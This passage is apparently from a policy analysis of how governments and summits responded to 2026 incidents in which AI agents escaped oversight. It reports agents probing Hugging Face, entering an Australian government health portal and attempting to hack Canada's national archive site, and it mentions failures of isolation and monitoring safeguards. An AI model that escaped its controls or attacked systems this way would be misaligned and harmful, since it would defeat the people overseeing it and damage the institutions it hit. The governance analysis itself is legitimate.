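There is no public sign that any host called governments together through the summit series or that the network of institutes met about the incidents. The British institute coordinates the network, but it handled its own incident as a national body. It notified GitHub, the platform its agent had used, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind.

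France came closest, because its foreign minister chaired the Security Council meeting. But France could call that meeting because it held the Council's presidency that month, not because it had hosted an AI summit. The meeting ended without an agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that bodies like the Council should share good practice and help countries build their own capacity rather than create a global regime. The Chinese ambassador asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, as am730's *AI巨頭赴安理會示警失控風險* reported.

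*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 21 countries and the European Commission also raised the possibility of an international oversight body. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, they asked UN members to explore the idea. The Geneva summit, then nine months away, would have been an obvious place to discuss such a body.

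### What a standing team could have added

A standing team could have saved time. Nine weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the Security Council meeting. If the summits had included the interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues recommend, and a team had been allowed to call one early, officials could have shared what they knew in August. The team could also have reminded them that ministers in Seoul had already named escape from human oversight as a severe risk, and that nobody had written the threshold proposals.

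A secretariat could also have kept a shared record of incidents. The Eurasia Review article points out that there is no common international record of agents' failures and near misses. It proposes reports stating what task an agent had, which limit it crossed, how people stopped it and what the effects were. With these reports, an official in one country could see whether an agent had behaved the same way elsewhere.

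The network of institutes had incidents to compare, including some in two member countries, Australia and Canada. Agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May, according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal with health statistics. Agents that may also have been OpenAI's tried to hack the website of Canada's national archive on 28 May and 9 June, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

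But a record contains only what people report. The research lab Transluce did not alert the Canadian government until 28 September, so Canada could hardly have warned anyone in June. To catch the pattern earlier, governments would have had to require companies and website owners to report such incidents quickly, which takes national laws rather than a summit secretariat.

A summit team also could not have found out why the agents behaved as they did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious cases. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The companies can refuse that access unless a law compels them to give it. The UN panel still published a useful brief without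 the power to compel access, tracing the incident to simultaneous failures in several safeguards, including network isolation and monitoring, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

A secretariat would not have changed the American position either. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His government then agreed to an incident channel with China, which suggests that it objected more to a global body than to cooperation. A summit secretariat could have avoided the same objection only if it did not appear to seek control over AI.

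Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published four months before OpenAI's disclosure, argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, a standing team would be most useful before the crisis, because it could have a draft agreement ready when leaders want one. The 2026 incidents brought AI executives before the Security Council but did not produce an agreement there, and a draft would have helped only if the United States and China had been willing to consider it. For now, the Swiss government decides whether the incidents will be on the agenda in Geneva.
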